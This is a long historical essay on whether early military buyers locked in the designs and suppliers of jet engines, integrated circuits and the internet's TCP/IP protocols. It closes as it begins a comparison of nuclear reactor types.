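RAND's cost model gives a rough idea of how much these transfers saved. In its worked example, an all-new fighter engine costs $4.84 billion to develop and takes 51 months, while a derivative of an existing engine costs $780 million and takes 33 months, in 2001 dollars. The gap exaggerates the benefit of reuse, because the new engine also runs hotter and uses more advanced materials. RAND also warns that the estimates have large errors. The CF6 and CFM56 probably saved proportionally less than the example suggests, since both needed new fans.

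By 1970 the civil market was large enough to support some engines designed for airliners from the start, such as Pratt & Whitney's JT9D for the Boeing 747. Sens and Meyer (1970), in *Military/Commercial Aircraft Propulsion Relationships*, attribute the shift away from adapted military engines to the growth of that market.

### Could airlines have got there without the military?

Britain's de Havilland Comet carried its first paying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before the 707. Metal fatigue in the fuselage, not an engine fault, destroyed two Comets in 1954 and ended that early lead. The Comet shows that an airline was willing to buy jets before it could get the J57. But its Ghost engine was an enlarged version of the one in de Havilland's Vampire fighter, so we cannot infer from the Comet what would have happened without military money.

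Rolls-Royce's RB211 is a clearer example of a civil engine, designed in the late 1960s for Lockheed's TriStar airliner without a military order. The engine worked, and its descendants still power large airliners, but the cost of developing it bankrupted the company in February 1971. The British government, which had already promised to pay much of that cost, nationalized Rolls-Royce to keep it going. A company could develop a large engine for airlines alone, but it ran a high risk of bankruptcy and, in this case, still needed public money.

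Ruttan argues that military research and buying were "primarily responsible" for the move from propellers to jets. José Luis Ricón replies in Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* (2015) that Whittle and von Ohain started with private money, and that military support sped up progress in aviation but was not essential to it. Gholz adds in *Eisenhower versus the Spin-off Story* (2011) that military spending on jets both helped and hurt the commercial industry. For instance, engineers working on bombers were unavailable to work on airliners.

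Airlines also had their own reasons to want jets. In their 1982 study of the commercial aircraft industry, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg stressed the role of civil regulation alongside military research. American regulators limited competition on fares, so airlines competed by offering newer and faster aircraft. Ricón's view therefore seems closer to the truth for the jet engine as a whole, though jets could have arrived much later without military buyers. Early jets used a lot of fuel and wore out quickly, so only air forces had a strong reason to buy them in large numbers.

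The choice of axial over centrifugal compressors fails the four-part test for lock-in. The axial design lasted because it suited large aircraft better. Centrifugal engines were a workable rival, and Pratt & Whitney built Rolls-Royce's Nene under license after the war. But airlines also wanted the fuel savings of axial engines, and de Havilland switched to the axial Rolls-Royce Avon for later Comets. Manufacturers still use centrifugal compressors in smaller engines, including those of many helicopters.

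Propellers are slightly better evidence for lock-in. Turboprops, in which a gas turbine turns a propeller, used less fuel than early jets and sold well for short routes. In the 1980s GE tested an engine with exposed, curved fan blades that was expected to bring some of those fuel savings to faster airliners. It never went into production because, at the fuel prices of the time, the savings did not justify the cost of development. The cost of replacing the existing design partly protected it, but low fuel prices explain the outcome better than military orders placed decades earlier.

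### Why so few companies make engines

Five American companies led the field in the late 1940s: GE, Westinghouse, Pratt & Whitney, Allison and Curtiss-Wright. Today GE, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce dominate large airliner engines, partly through joint ventures such as GE's with Safran, the French successor to SNECMA. China's state-owned airliner manufacturer still depends on foreign engines, and ITIF's *COMAC* (2026) urges the United States and its allies to stop supplying them.

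Early military contracts did not decide which jet engine makers survived. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines*, the Army gave much of its wartime jet work to GE, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers because it thought the big engine makers were too busy. Late in the war, the government banned Pratt & Whitney and Curtiss-Wright from jet research. Pratt & Whitney recovered and took the lead, while Westinghouse left the business around 1960 despite years of Navy support. Curtiss-Wright never recovered after the Air Force canceled its J67 engine, citing poor performance during the Korean War.

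GE is the best example of a company that owed its position to military orders, which helped it end Pratt & Whitney's dominance of the airline market. It had made turbochargers but no complete aircraft engines before Arnold brought it Whittle's design. Its first airliner engine went into only about a hundred aircraft, and in the 1960s Pratt & Whitney powered most Western jets. GE returned to airliners with the CF6, which was based on the military TF39. The core of another military engine, the F101, then helped it replace Pratt & Whitney as the engine supplier for the Boeing 737.

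Pratt & Whitney's F100 fighter engine suffered stalls and broken turbine blades, and the company and the Air Force argued over who should pay for repairs. The Air Force responded by funding a rival GE engine based on the F101. From 1984 to 1989, it divided its F-16 engine orders each year according to the two companies' offers, and each received about half overall. Most studies found little or no net saving from the competition, although many in the services believed it had produced more reliable engines. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, give competition part of the credit, along with the low technical risk of improving existing designs.

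The small number of companies has more to do with the cost of developing engines. Across 24 military turbofan programs, RAND found that doubling output reduced the cost of each engine by only about 3 percent on average, so production experience saves little and sales matter mainly because they spread the development cost. RAND estimated that cost at $4.84 billion. A company that sold 1,000 engines would need to recover $4.84 million on each, compared with the $5.8 million it would cost to build the 375th. With 5,000 sales, the development cost falls to under $1 million per engine. Britain's history supports this explanation. Its government made firms share their jet technology during the war, while the American government discouraged sharing, yet by the end of 1966 Rolls-Royce had absorbed its last large British competitor.

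The four-part test gives a mixed result for suppliers. Capable rivals existed, and military orders made GE an engine company, but they cannot explain Pratt & Whitney's survival in the same way. It is hard to judge whether GE's position outlasted military demand, because GE now has a large airline business but still sells engines to the armed forces. Switching costs are real, since an airline that changes engines has to retrain mechanics and buy new spare parts, and an existing aircraft may need expensive modification and recertification. But those costs are easier to avoid when an airline buys a new type of aircraft, and GE won much of its business from Pratt & Whitney through such purchases.

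## Did military buyers choose the integrated circuit?

The US government bought nearly every integrated circuit sold in 1962 and 1963. By 1968 civilian sales had grown so fast that the government bought little more than a third by value. Jet engine makers never lost their military customers, so the chip is a better test of whether a design can survive without its first customer. The armed forces had also spent millions of dollars on other ways to shrink electronics before they bought a design that came from outside those programs.

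### From tubes to transistors

An electronic circuit is made of components such as transistors, which switch or amplify a current; resistors, which limit it; and capacitors, which store charge. Until the 1960s, manufacturers made these components separately and then soldered them together. An integrated circuit has all its components and the connections between them in or on a single piece of semiconductor, a material such as silicon whose conductivity engineers can control.

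The armed forces cared most about reliability. Their wartime equipment used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and broke easily. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the government's role in microelectronics, cites a 1952 finding that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Equipment was also getting more complicated. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many tubes and similar components as the wartime B-17, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 Air Force Systems Command report. Transistors lasted longer than tubes, but every extra component still needed soldered joints, any of which could fail.

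Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 because it wanted better switches and amplifiers for telephone networks. Slomovic reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part. But by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, according to Ruttan, and it helped several companies build factories.

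The government's share of US semiconductor sales rose from 38 percent in 1955 to 48 percent in 1960, according to Slomovic. Ruttan puts the defense share in 1960 at almost 80 percent, which looks too high. Texas Instruments, a leading transistor maker, estimated the share at 50 percent.

### Silicon or germanium?

The first transistors used germanium, which was easier to purify than silicon and worked at higher frequencies. But germanium transistors failed at high temperatures, and the armed forces needed parts that would work in missiles and aircraft. To meet that need, Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors in 1954, and it had no competitor for three years.

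Military buyers therefore gave silicon an early market that it might not have found among makers of radios and hearing aids, but they did not drive germanium out. Silicon transistors became faster than germanium ones only in 1961, according to the timeline in *IC at Fifty*, and production of silicon devices did not pass that of germanium devices until 1966.

Silicon also forms a stable layer of oxide on its surface, which protects the components underneath and insulates them from metal connections laid on top. This made silicon much better suited to integrated circuits. The military had wanted silicon because it tolerated heat, so its early support was partly a lucky choice.

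### The programs that lost

In the 1950s each service had its own plan for smaller electronics. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which designed modules that machines could assemble, each a stack of components topped by a vacuum tube. The project worked, but transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended in 1953.

The Army's Micro-Module program descended directly from Tinkertoy but used transistors in place of tubes. The Army spent $26 million on it between 1957 and 1963, mostly at the electronics company RCA. The modules were smaller and somewhat more reliable than ordinary transistor circuits, but they still contained separate parts that had to be joined. The Navy also backed thin-film circuits, in which manufacturers deposited resistors and capacitors as films on an inactive base and then attached separate transistors.

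The Air Force proposed "molecular electronics", in which a solid block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without containing parts that matched the usual transistors and resistors. In April 1959 it gave Westinghouse a contract to develop such blocks. Scientists and the Pentagon's advisory group had criticized the plan because it started from abstract requirements and lacked an established scientific basis. Westinghouse demonstrated working devices, including an amplifier for a record player in 1960, but designers had no general method for turning the circuit they needed into a block of material.

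Jack Kilby had already found a more practical approach at Texas Instruments. He realized that resistors and capacitors, like transistors, could be made from semiconductor material. In September 1958 he demonstrated a circuit on a single bar of germanium, though he still had to connect the parts by hand. The company paid for this work itself, although it knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics.

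Robert Noyce solved that problem at Fairchild Semiconductor, a young California company. Fairchild had developed the planar process, which forms transistors beneath a flat layer of silicon oxide. In 1959 Noyce proposed depositing metal connections on top of the oxide, so a factory could make the components and their wiring in one sequence of steps.

The integrated circuit removed most of the soldered joints that remained in the Micro-Module. Unlike molecular electronics, it let engineers keep using familiar circuit designs and existing transistor-making equipment.

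Slomovic finds that Kilby's integrated circuit did not fit any of the military services' programs. Her account is more convincing than that of Air Force Systems Command, which describes the circuit as the first practical result of the molecular electronics idea and gives the Air Force much of the credit. The Air Force did recognize the device's value quickly. It gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop silicon circuits, and later paid the company to work out how to manufacture them. In October 1961 Texas Instruments showed officials two computers that did the same job, one built from separate components and a far smaller one built from integrated circuits.

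### Minuteman and Apollo

Many civilian customers were skeptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors in 1960, decided against them for its System/360 computers. Two government projects provided the large orders that manufacturers needed. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile.

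The Minuteman decision was close to a direct contest between the rival technologies. The Air Force wanted the missile to fly farther without reducing its payload or reliability. It could either pay for a new propulsion system or make the guidance electronics lighter. Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that was designing the guidance system, compared thin films, Micro-Modules and integrated circuits, and recommended integrated circuits. The Air Force agreed, even though the military had funded the other two for years.

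The usual figures for the early market come from John Tilton's 1971 book on the semiconductor industry. Slomovic reprints the sales figures, and the prices are those generally quoted from the same book:

| Year | US sales ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
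| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Writers often call these shares "military", but they include purchases by NASA and other civilian agencies. The shares for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) reprints another series, in which the government's share was only 55 percent in 1965, though the total market was the same $79 million. Both series show the same steep decline, but the exact year the government's share fell below half is uncertain.

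Other sources mostly support Tilton's prices. The Air Force's 1965 report says that manufacturers sold about two million circuits in 1964, and forecasts sales of eight million in 1965 and 27 million in 1966. Dividing the sales in the table by these numbers gives average prices of about $20.50, $9.90 and $5.50, all within a fifth of Tilton's. His 1963 price is less certain, since Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) gives an average of $20. Support for his 1962 price of $50 is weak. FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*, an anonymous online history, says that the first circuits ordered for Apollo cost $43.50 each.

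### Why early orders made chips cheaper

Chip makers process many identical circuits together on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Much of the cost of processing a wafer is the same however many of its circuits work, so the cost of each usable chip depends heavily on the proportion that do. Slomovic reports that in the 1970s, typically about 9 percent of circuits worked for a new product and 26 percent for a mature one. Manufacturers learn to avoid defects mainly by making more chips. Tilton estimated that the cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time total output to date doubled.

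The table fits that estimate. Dividing sales by prices implies that manufacturers had sold about 80,000 circuits by the end of 1962 and 244 million by the end of 1968. Cumulative output therefore doubled between eleven and twelve times, and the price fell by about 23 percent per doubling.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much government orders helped civilian buyers. By the end of 1964, manufacturers had sold about 2.8 million circuits, about 360,000 of them to civilians, assuming everyone paid the average price. If manufacturers had learned only from those 360,000 sales, their costs would have been more than twice as high. By the end of 1968, civilians had bought about 140 million circuits, and costs would have been only about a quarter higher if manufacturers had learned from those sales alone.

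Government orders therefore mattered most at the beginning. The calculation probably understates their effect, because it assumes that civilians would have bought as many chips at higher prices. Many would have waited, which would have delayed the learning.

Average prices fell for reasons besides learning. The armed forces paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices in the late 1950s. If that gap continued, average prices would have fallen as the share of civilian customers grew, even if no individual chip had become cheaper. In 1965 Electronics World listed a simple Fairchild circuit at 99 cents, far below that year's average. Competition also contributed, and in May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was already asking whether a price war had begun.

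Large military orders continued. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation had ordered $16 million worth of integrated circuits, about a fifth of that year's market. The first commercial product to use an integrated circuit was a Zenith hearing aid, with a circuit adapted from one in a NASA satellite.

### How the know-how spread

A missile program could not depend on a chip that only one small company knew how to make, so the military required suppliers to arrange a second source in the United States. Mowery explains that companies had to share enough about their manufacturing processes for the two manufacturers' versions to match.

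Slomovic found that this created little ill will. New companies could reassure customers by letting a larger firm make their chip as well, or could earn money by making another company's chip while they developed their own. The military also told manufacturers in detail how their chips performed. Its strict standards for heat, radiation and failure rates pushed manufacturers to find out why parts failed, and they applied what they learned to civilian chips.

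The Justice Department also helped spread semiconductor technology, for reasons unrelated to defense. It sued AT&T under antitrust law in 1949, which made the company wary of trying to dominate a new industry. In 1951 Bell Laboratories held a symposium on transistors for 301 people from industry, the armed forces and universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement. AT&T agreed to keep to the telephone business, and it licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone for nominal fees, asking for access to the licensees' patents in return. AT&T owned the most important patents, and without this licensing it might have controlled who could enter the industry.

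In synthetic rubber, having to share had discouraged companies such as Goodrich from developing their best ideas. Chip makers also had to share, but they still had good reasons to innovate because they sold their products for profit, while the rubber companies ran government plants for a fee. The first company to sell a new chip could charge high prices and win many customers before others caught up.

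The US military was also willing to buy from newcomers. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that new firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Western European defense ministries gave most of their research money and orders to established suppliers. That may help explain why Europe produced only about 7 percent of the world's integrated circuits in 1978, although its military programs were also much smaller.

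### Success without military research money

Fairchild developed its first integrated circuits "without government support", according to the Air Force's own history, but it still benefited from military demand. The same history says Fairchild was to supply 50,000 circuits for a single teletype system, and the company also supplied chips for early Apollo computers. Fairchild could choose its own research and sell the results to the government afterwards.

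Fairchild was not unusual in this respect. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found that essentially none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in meeting the military's needs.

Japan built a large semiconductor industry with very little military demand. Its companies licensed American transistor technology in the 1950s and used it in portable radios, and later put chips in calculators and other consumer goods. Japan's share of world integrated-circuit production rose from 18 percent in 1978 to 30 percent in 1985, and by 1985 five of the ten largest companies selling semiconductors on the open market were Japanese. But Japanese firms entered after American government orders had made chips cheaper, so their success does not show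 that consumer demand could have started the industry just as early.

Calculators also led to the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on one chip. Intel introduced it in 1971 after a Japanese calculator company ordered a set of chips. By then American commercial customers were more important to chip makers than the armed forces, whose special requirements and small, unpredictable orders made them unattractive customers. Military chips could survive more heat and vibration than commercial ones but often lagged behind in performance.

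The Pentagon tried to catch up through the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, which ran from 1980 to 1990 and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic reported in 1988 that the program had met its first technical goals, but that only one aircraft, a version of the F-111, was getting the new chips. Mowery judges that the program failed to meet its objectives. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) also finds no major technical advances, though it credits the program with encouraging companies to do more long-term research. By the mid-1980s, the military's share of the chip market had fallen to about 7 percent, closer to its position in frontier AI today than to its dominance in 1962.

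### Was the integrated circuit locked in?

The integrated circuit meets the first condition of the four-part test. Micro-Modules and thin-film circuits both worked, and IBM's System/360 succeeded commercially in the mid-1960s without integrated circuits.

Military demand probably affected when civilian buyers adopted the integrated circuit more than whether they did. Government orders created the early market, and without them civilian buyers might have used other kinds of circuit for several more years. But those buyers also wanted smaller, cheaper and more reliable electronics. IBM used integrated circuits in the main line of computers it announced in 1970, though it was free to choose something else.

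The integrated circuit outlasted military demand because manufacturers kept fitting more components onto each chip, which made the design steadily better than its rivals. Switching costs do not explain its survival, since manufacturers brought out a new generation every two or three years and were rarely tied to old products for long. Silicon is harder to replace, because any new material now has to compete with decades of investment in silicon factories and skills. But silicon's oxide layer would have given it a large advantage over germanium even without the military's early support.

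Military research contracts did even less to determine the design. The Army's Micro-Module disappeared, and the Air Force dropped molecular electronics in favor of the circuits it was buying. Westinghouse did not gain a lasting position in integrated circuits either. Elektronik (1970) reported that the company had never made a profit on them and had stopped making them.

Military purchase orders had more effect on suppliers, but the industry remained open to newcomers. Texas Instruments used military sales of silicon transistors to become the largest American company selling semiconductors on the open market, and it still ranked first in integrated circuits in 1980. But five of the ten leading integrated-circuit makers in 1975 had not been among the top ten semiconductor companies in 1965. One of them was Intel, which was founded in 1968 and already ranked fourth.

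## Which features of the internet come from its military origin?

Chip makers brought out a new generation every few years, but the internet still relies heavily on Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), a 1981 packet format that the US Defense Department made its standard in the early 1980s. About half of Google's users still connected through it in 2026. The department had far more control over IPv4 than over chips because it paid for the design, owned the first network to use it and could order everyone on that network to switch.

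### Packets and protocols

The telephone system of the 1960s used circuit switching, which reserved a line for the length of each call. Packet switching cuts a message into small blocks, labels each with its destination and sends them separately, so many users can share the same lines. The receiving computer puts the blocks back together. Paul Baran at RAND, who wanted military communications to survive a nuclear attack, came up with the idea independently of Donald Davies at Britain's civilian National Physical Laboratory.

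The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969. Its purpose was more ordinary than Baran's. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's main designers, explains in Scientific American's *Vint Cerf* (2009) that every computer science department ARPA funded wanted the most advanced computers, and a network let them share.

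In 1973 Cerf and Robert Kahn began designing what became TCP/IP, a way to connect the ARPANET to networks that used radio and satellites. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet a header with the addresses of its sender and destination. Machines now called routers pass the packet from one network to the next, without keeping a record of the connection it belongs to. Packets can arrive out of order or not at all, so the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the computers at either end, numbers the data, puts it in order and has missing pieces sent again.

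A packet that travels on its own like this, with no connection set up in advance, is called a datagram. Cerf and Kahn drew on the work of Louis Pouzin, who had designed datagrams for Cyclades, a French research network. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", in which the network first sets up a path and then keeps track of it, much like a telephone exchange.

### How the Pentagon spread TCP/IP

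According to Cerf and Aboba, programmers wrote the first versions of TCP at Stanford, University College London and BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's switches. In November 1977 a test connected the ARPANET to a radio network and a satellite network. The Defense Department published TCP and IP as standards in 1980, and ARPA told its contractors to stop using the ARPANET's older protocol by 1 January 1983.

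Andrew Malis, who managed the changeover, recalled in a 2020 mailing-list exchange that he added a filter to the network's switches. The filter dropped packets in the old protocol, one computer at a time, following an official list from DARPA. With some exceptions, contractors who had not switched lost their connection.

The department also made TCP/IP cheap to adopt. It paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, most famously the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. According to Janet Abbate's *Inventing the Internet* (1999), the department also set up a $20 million fund to help computer manufacturers do the same. The wartime rubber plants had cost 35 times as much as this fund, even before adjusting for inflation.

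### What the designers put first

David Clark of MIT took charge of the architecture of TCP/IP in 1981. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988), he wrote that its basic goal was to connect existing networks. He then listed seven secondary goals in order of importance and warned that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

| Rank | Goal | Result |
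|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep working when networks or routers fail | Only the computers at either end keep track of a conversation |
| 2 | Support several types of service | TCP and IP became separate protocols |
| 3 | Work over many kinds of network | A network only has to carry packets fairly reliably |
| 4 | Let different organizations manage their own parts | Partly met, but staff had to set many routing rules by hand |
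| 5 | Be cost-effective | Long headers waste capacity when packets are short |
| 6 | Make it easy to attach a computer | Each computer needs its own complex software |
| 7 | Account for the resources people use | Very few tools for doing so |

Clark called the approach to the first goal "fate-sharing", in which the computers at each end of a conversation store its state. Any number of routers can then fail, and the conversation can resume once a path exists again. The state is lost only if one of those computers fails, which would end the conversation anyway. Some networks instead stored the state in their switches and kept copies in case one failed, but this works only if at least one copy survives.

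The second goal explains why TCP became optional. In live speech, a listener barely notices the short silence left by a missing packet, but waiting for TCP to resend it delays everything that follows. The design met its low-ranked goals less well. For example, when someone typed a single character on a distant computer, the packet carried 40 bytes of header for one byte of data.

Clark used "accountability" to mean tracking who used how much of the network, as a telephone company does for billing. He linked the high rank of survivability and the low rank of accountability to the military sponsor. In wartime, getting whatever equipment is available to work matters more than recording its use in detail. He thought a network designed mainly for business would have put accountability near the top and survivability near the bottom.

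Military purchasing also made it harder to ensure that the internet would be fast. The project was writing specifications that would become military standards, but the designers did not know how to include requirements for speed, and contractors had little reason to meet a requirement that was not in the standard. The same problem could affect safety terms in AI contracts.

### Security came later

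The word "security" does not appear in Clark's list of goals. The original paper discusses failures at length without suggesting that anyone might cause them on purpose. In a 2013 commentary, Clark found the missing word odd and could not reconstruct what the designers had been thinking.

Some later problems follow from how the designers ranked their goals. Clark writes that the network has few ways to control a computer that misbehaves, because routers keep no record of conversations. TCP/IP also does not check that a packet comes from the address in its header, which allows several kinds of attack, according to Kostyuk and Landau (2022). A company that charged for traffic would have needed to know who sent it, so a commercial design might have made false addresses harder to use.

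The link to the internet's military origin is weaker for another well-known problem, in which one network wrongly announces that it is the route to another's addresses. In 2008, for example, Pakistan tried to block YouTube within its borders and made the site unreachable for much of the world. Engineers at Cisco and IBM designed BGP, the protocol responsible, in 1989, when the people building the internet already knew that separately run networks did not fully trust each other.

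The armed forces did pay attention to security in general. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) describes an encryption device that BBN developed for packet networks around 1973. Ricker (2026) recalls in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* that other parts of the Defense Department paid for most of the research on secure computers. The military protected its secrets with separate equipment and programs, while the shared protocols came from a small group of researchers who mostly trusted each other.

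### Did secrecy keep encryption out?

Cerf has said that the only encryption technology he could get in 1973 was classified. He began working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure version of the internet in 1975, but could not tell his colleagues about it.

In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, he also blames bad timing. Older encryption methods required both computers to have the same secret key in advance, which is impractical for strangers on a large network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which avoided this problem but was still only mathematics. RSA, the first practical public version, appeared around the time Cerf's group was settling the protocols in 1978. British intelligence had discovered the same approach years earlier and kept it secret, so secrecy was partly responsible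 for the bad timing.

These explanations account for the 1978 design better than for what came after. The US government published an unclassified cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, in 1977, and more than four years passed between the 1978 design and the 1983 changeover. Some early designers later said they had heard secondhand that the NSA warned ARPA against building security into TCP/IP. Cerf says that businesses "just didn't care" about security because they saw no threat and did not yet depend on the internet.

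Engineers were slow to act even after attacks began. In a mailing-list discussion from May 2026 (Denny, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*), Brian Carpenter recalls that the physics laboratory CERN saw simple attacks from about 1986. Internet standards began to routinely include security sections around 1989, but most of these sections were weak for years. Secrecy therefore seems to have been one of several causes, and probably not the main one after the early 1980s.

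Encryption also proved easier to add than checks on senders and routes. Engineers added it in the 1990s with a protocol now called TLS, which runs on top of TCP. They didn't have to replace the routers, because TCP/IP leaves most of the work to the end computers. The United States still hindered the effort by restricting exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. Since then, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Landau, 2014), the NSA's defensive branch has quietly worked to make domestic communications more secure.

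### The government turns against its own standard

TCP/IP had a rival with much broader official support, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1975 an international group that included Cerf and Pouzin proposed a datagram standard to the body that set telephone standards, which rejected it as too risky. Cerf left to work for ARPA, and many of the others joined OSI, which began in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization. The historian Andrew Russell recounts this history in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*.

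OSI divided networking into seven layers, from cables to applications, and committees wrote standards for each. Any interested party could take part, which made agreement slow. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both. Governments still liked OSI. Almost all of them opposed the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015).

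The US government also came to favor OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to require OSI in the computers they bought after August 1990, under a specification called the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). According to an opinion article in CircleID (2019), GOSIP incorporated specifications from an NSA-led program, which gave it some of the security that TCP/IP lacked.

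GOSIP failed, and in 1995 the government allowed agencies to choose other protocols, including TCP/IP. Russell blames OSI's slow committees and its cost. Manufacturers had to buy paper copies of its standards, while anyone could use TCP/IP for free. In a mailing-list reply to Russell's article (*OSI*, 2013), Chiappa, an engineer who took part, adds that TCP/IP's head start was "really a Big Deal", because a bigger network lets each user reach more people.

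The government was able to force the switch to TCP/IP in 1983 because ARPA controlled the network and could cut off anyone who kept the old protocol. By 1990, when GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products, the government was one customer among many. US sales of computer communications had grown from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988. Agencies that bought OSI products could also keep using TCP/IP, and another part of the government, the National Science Foundation (NSF), was funding a national TCP/IP network. GOSIP shows that a purchasing rule may not be enough to displace a standard already in use, though it might have worked better if the government had stopped funding TCP/IP.

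OSI had one more chance in 1992, when internet leaders proposed replacing IPv4 with one of its protocols. Hundreds of engineers protested, which Russell attributes to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped oversee internet standards at the time, disagrees. He thinks the protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and that people were angry because the leaders chose it before the community had finished comparing the options.

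### Thirty years of replacing IPv4

IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, so there can be only about 4.3 billion of them. In the mid-1970s some designers proposed variable-length addresses, which could have grown with the network. Clark recalls that the group rejected the idea because routers of the time would have had difficulty reading them quickly enough. IPv6, the eventual replacement, dates from 1996 and uses 128-bit addresses.

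IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting through IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a lower figure, 42 percent, because APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, weights each economy by its number of internet users. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) notes that IPv6 is only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. That figure is probably too low for the internet as a whole, because exchanges miss much of the video that companies deliver from inside internet providers' own networks.

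Switching costs explain much of the delay. A computer that has only IPv6 cannot talk directly to one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to support both. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and stretched their supply of addresses by letting many devices share one. Newer companies had less to replace. APNIC cites the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio as one that built on IPv6. IPv6 adoption is 72 percent in India but 10 percent in Spain.

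The 32-bit address is a good example of lock-in, but its designers chose that length because of the limits of 1970s hardware rather than a military requirement, and a civilian team might well have done the same. Even a complete switch to IPv6 would leave the basic design in place, because IPv6 keeps the datagram.

### How much of this was military?

Civilians designed much of the internet and drove most of its early growth. Davies and Pouzin worked for civilian institutions in Europe. In the 1980s NSF funded two TCP/IP networks, CSNET for computer science departments and NSFNET for researchers more widely. European network operators formed RIPE in 1989 to coordinate their TCP/IP networks, although their governments favored OSI. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN and released it publicly in 1991. Abbate argues that the internet combined military priorities, such as survivability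 and performance, with the academic designers' preference for openness and shared authority.

The ARPANET was also a long-term Cold War research project, not a wartime purchase. The United States was fighting in Vietnam when it began, but the project involved no procurement surge. Its designers had a decade to test and revise TCP/IP before the network switched to it, while the planners of the rubber program had to choose a recipe within months. The internet is therefore evidence about military sponsorship and standards, but we can learn little from it about what happens when an army buys in a hurry.

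TCP/IP comes closer to passing the four-part test than the earlier designs. IBM's network system and the telephone companies' virtual circuits were workable rivals, although OSI was still mostly unimplemented when TCP/IP became established. Military money and the 1983 order gave TCP/IP its first large group of users, and it spread further after the Defense Department closed the ARPANET in 1990. Packet switching would almost certainly have become standard without the military, since all the main rivals used it.

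It is uncertain why TCP/IP lasted. It beat the rival OSI protocols in the early 1990s partly because of ordinary advantages: it was free and already worked. Switching costs became more important as the network grew, and by the time IPv4 addresses were running short, those costs were the main obstacle to change. Military sponsorship probably determined which protocols got a head start, and civilian use then made them hard to replace.

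The internet's military origin did not lock it into its early suppliers. Cerf and Kahn decided not to patent TCP/IP so nobody would have an excuse to avoid it. BBN had built the ARPANET's switches, but Cisco, founded in 1984, came to lead the market for routers.

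## When has a military design outlasted rivals that looked better?

The light-water nuclear reactor and the numerically controlled machine tool are better known than TCP/IP as cases where American military money helped a design beat rivals that might have served civilians better. The historian David Noble made this argument about machine tools in 1979, and the economist Robin Cowan made it about reactors in 1990.

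### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Most reactors need a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and a coolant to carry the heat away to make steam. Uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily, makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium.

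| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual early fuel | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide gas | Natural uranium | Britain, France |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |

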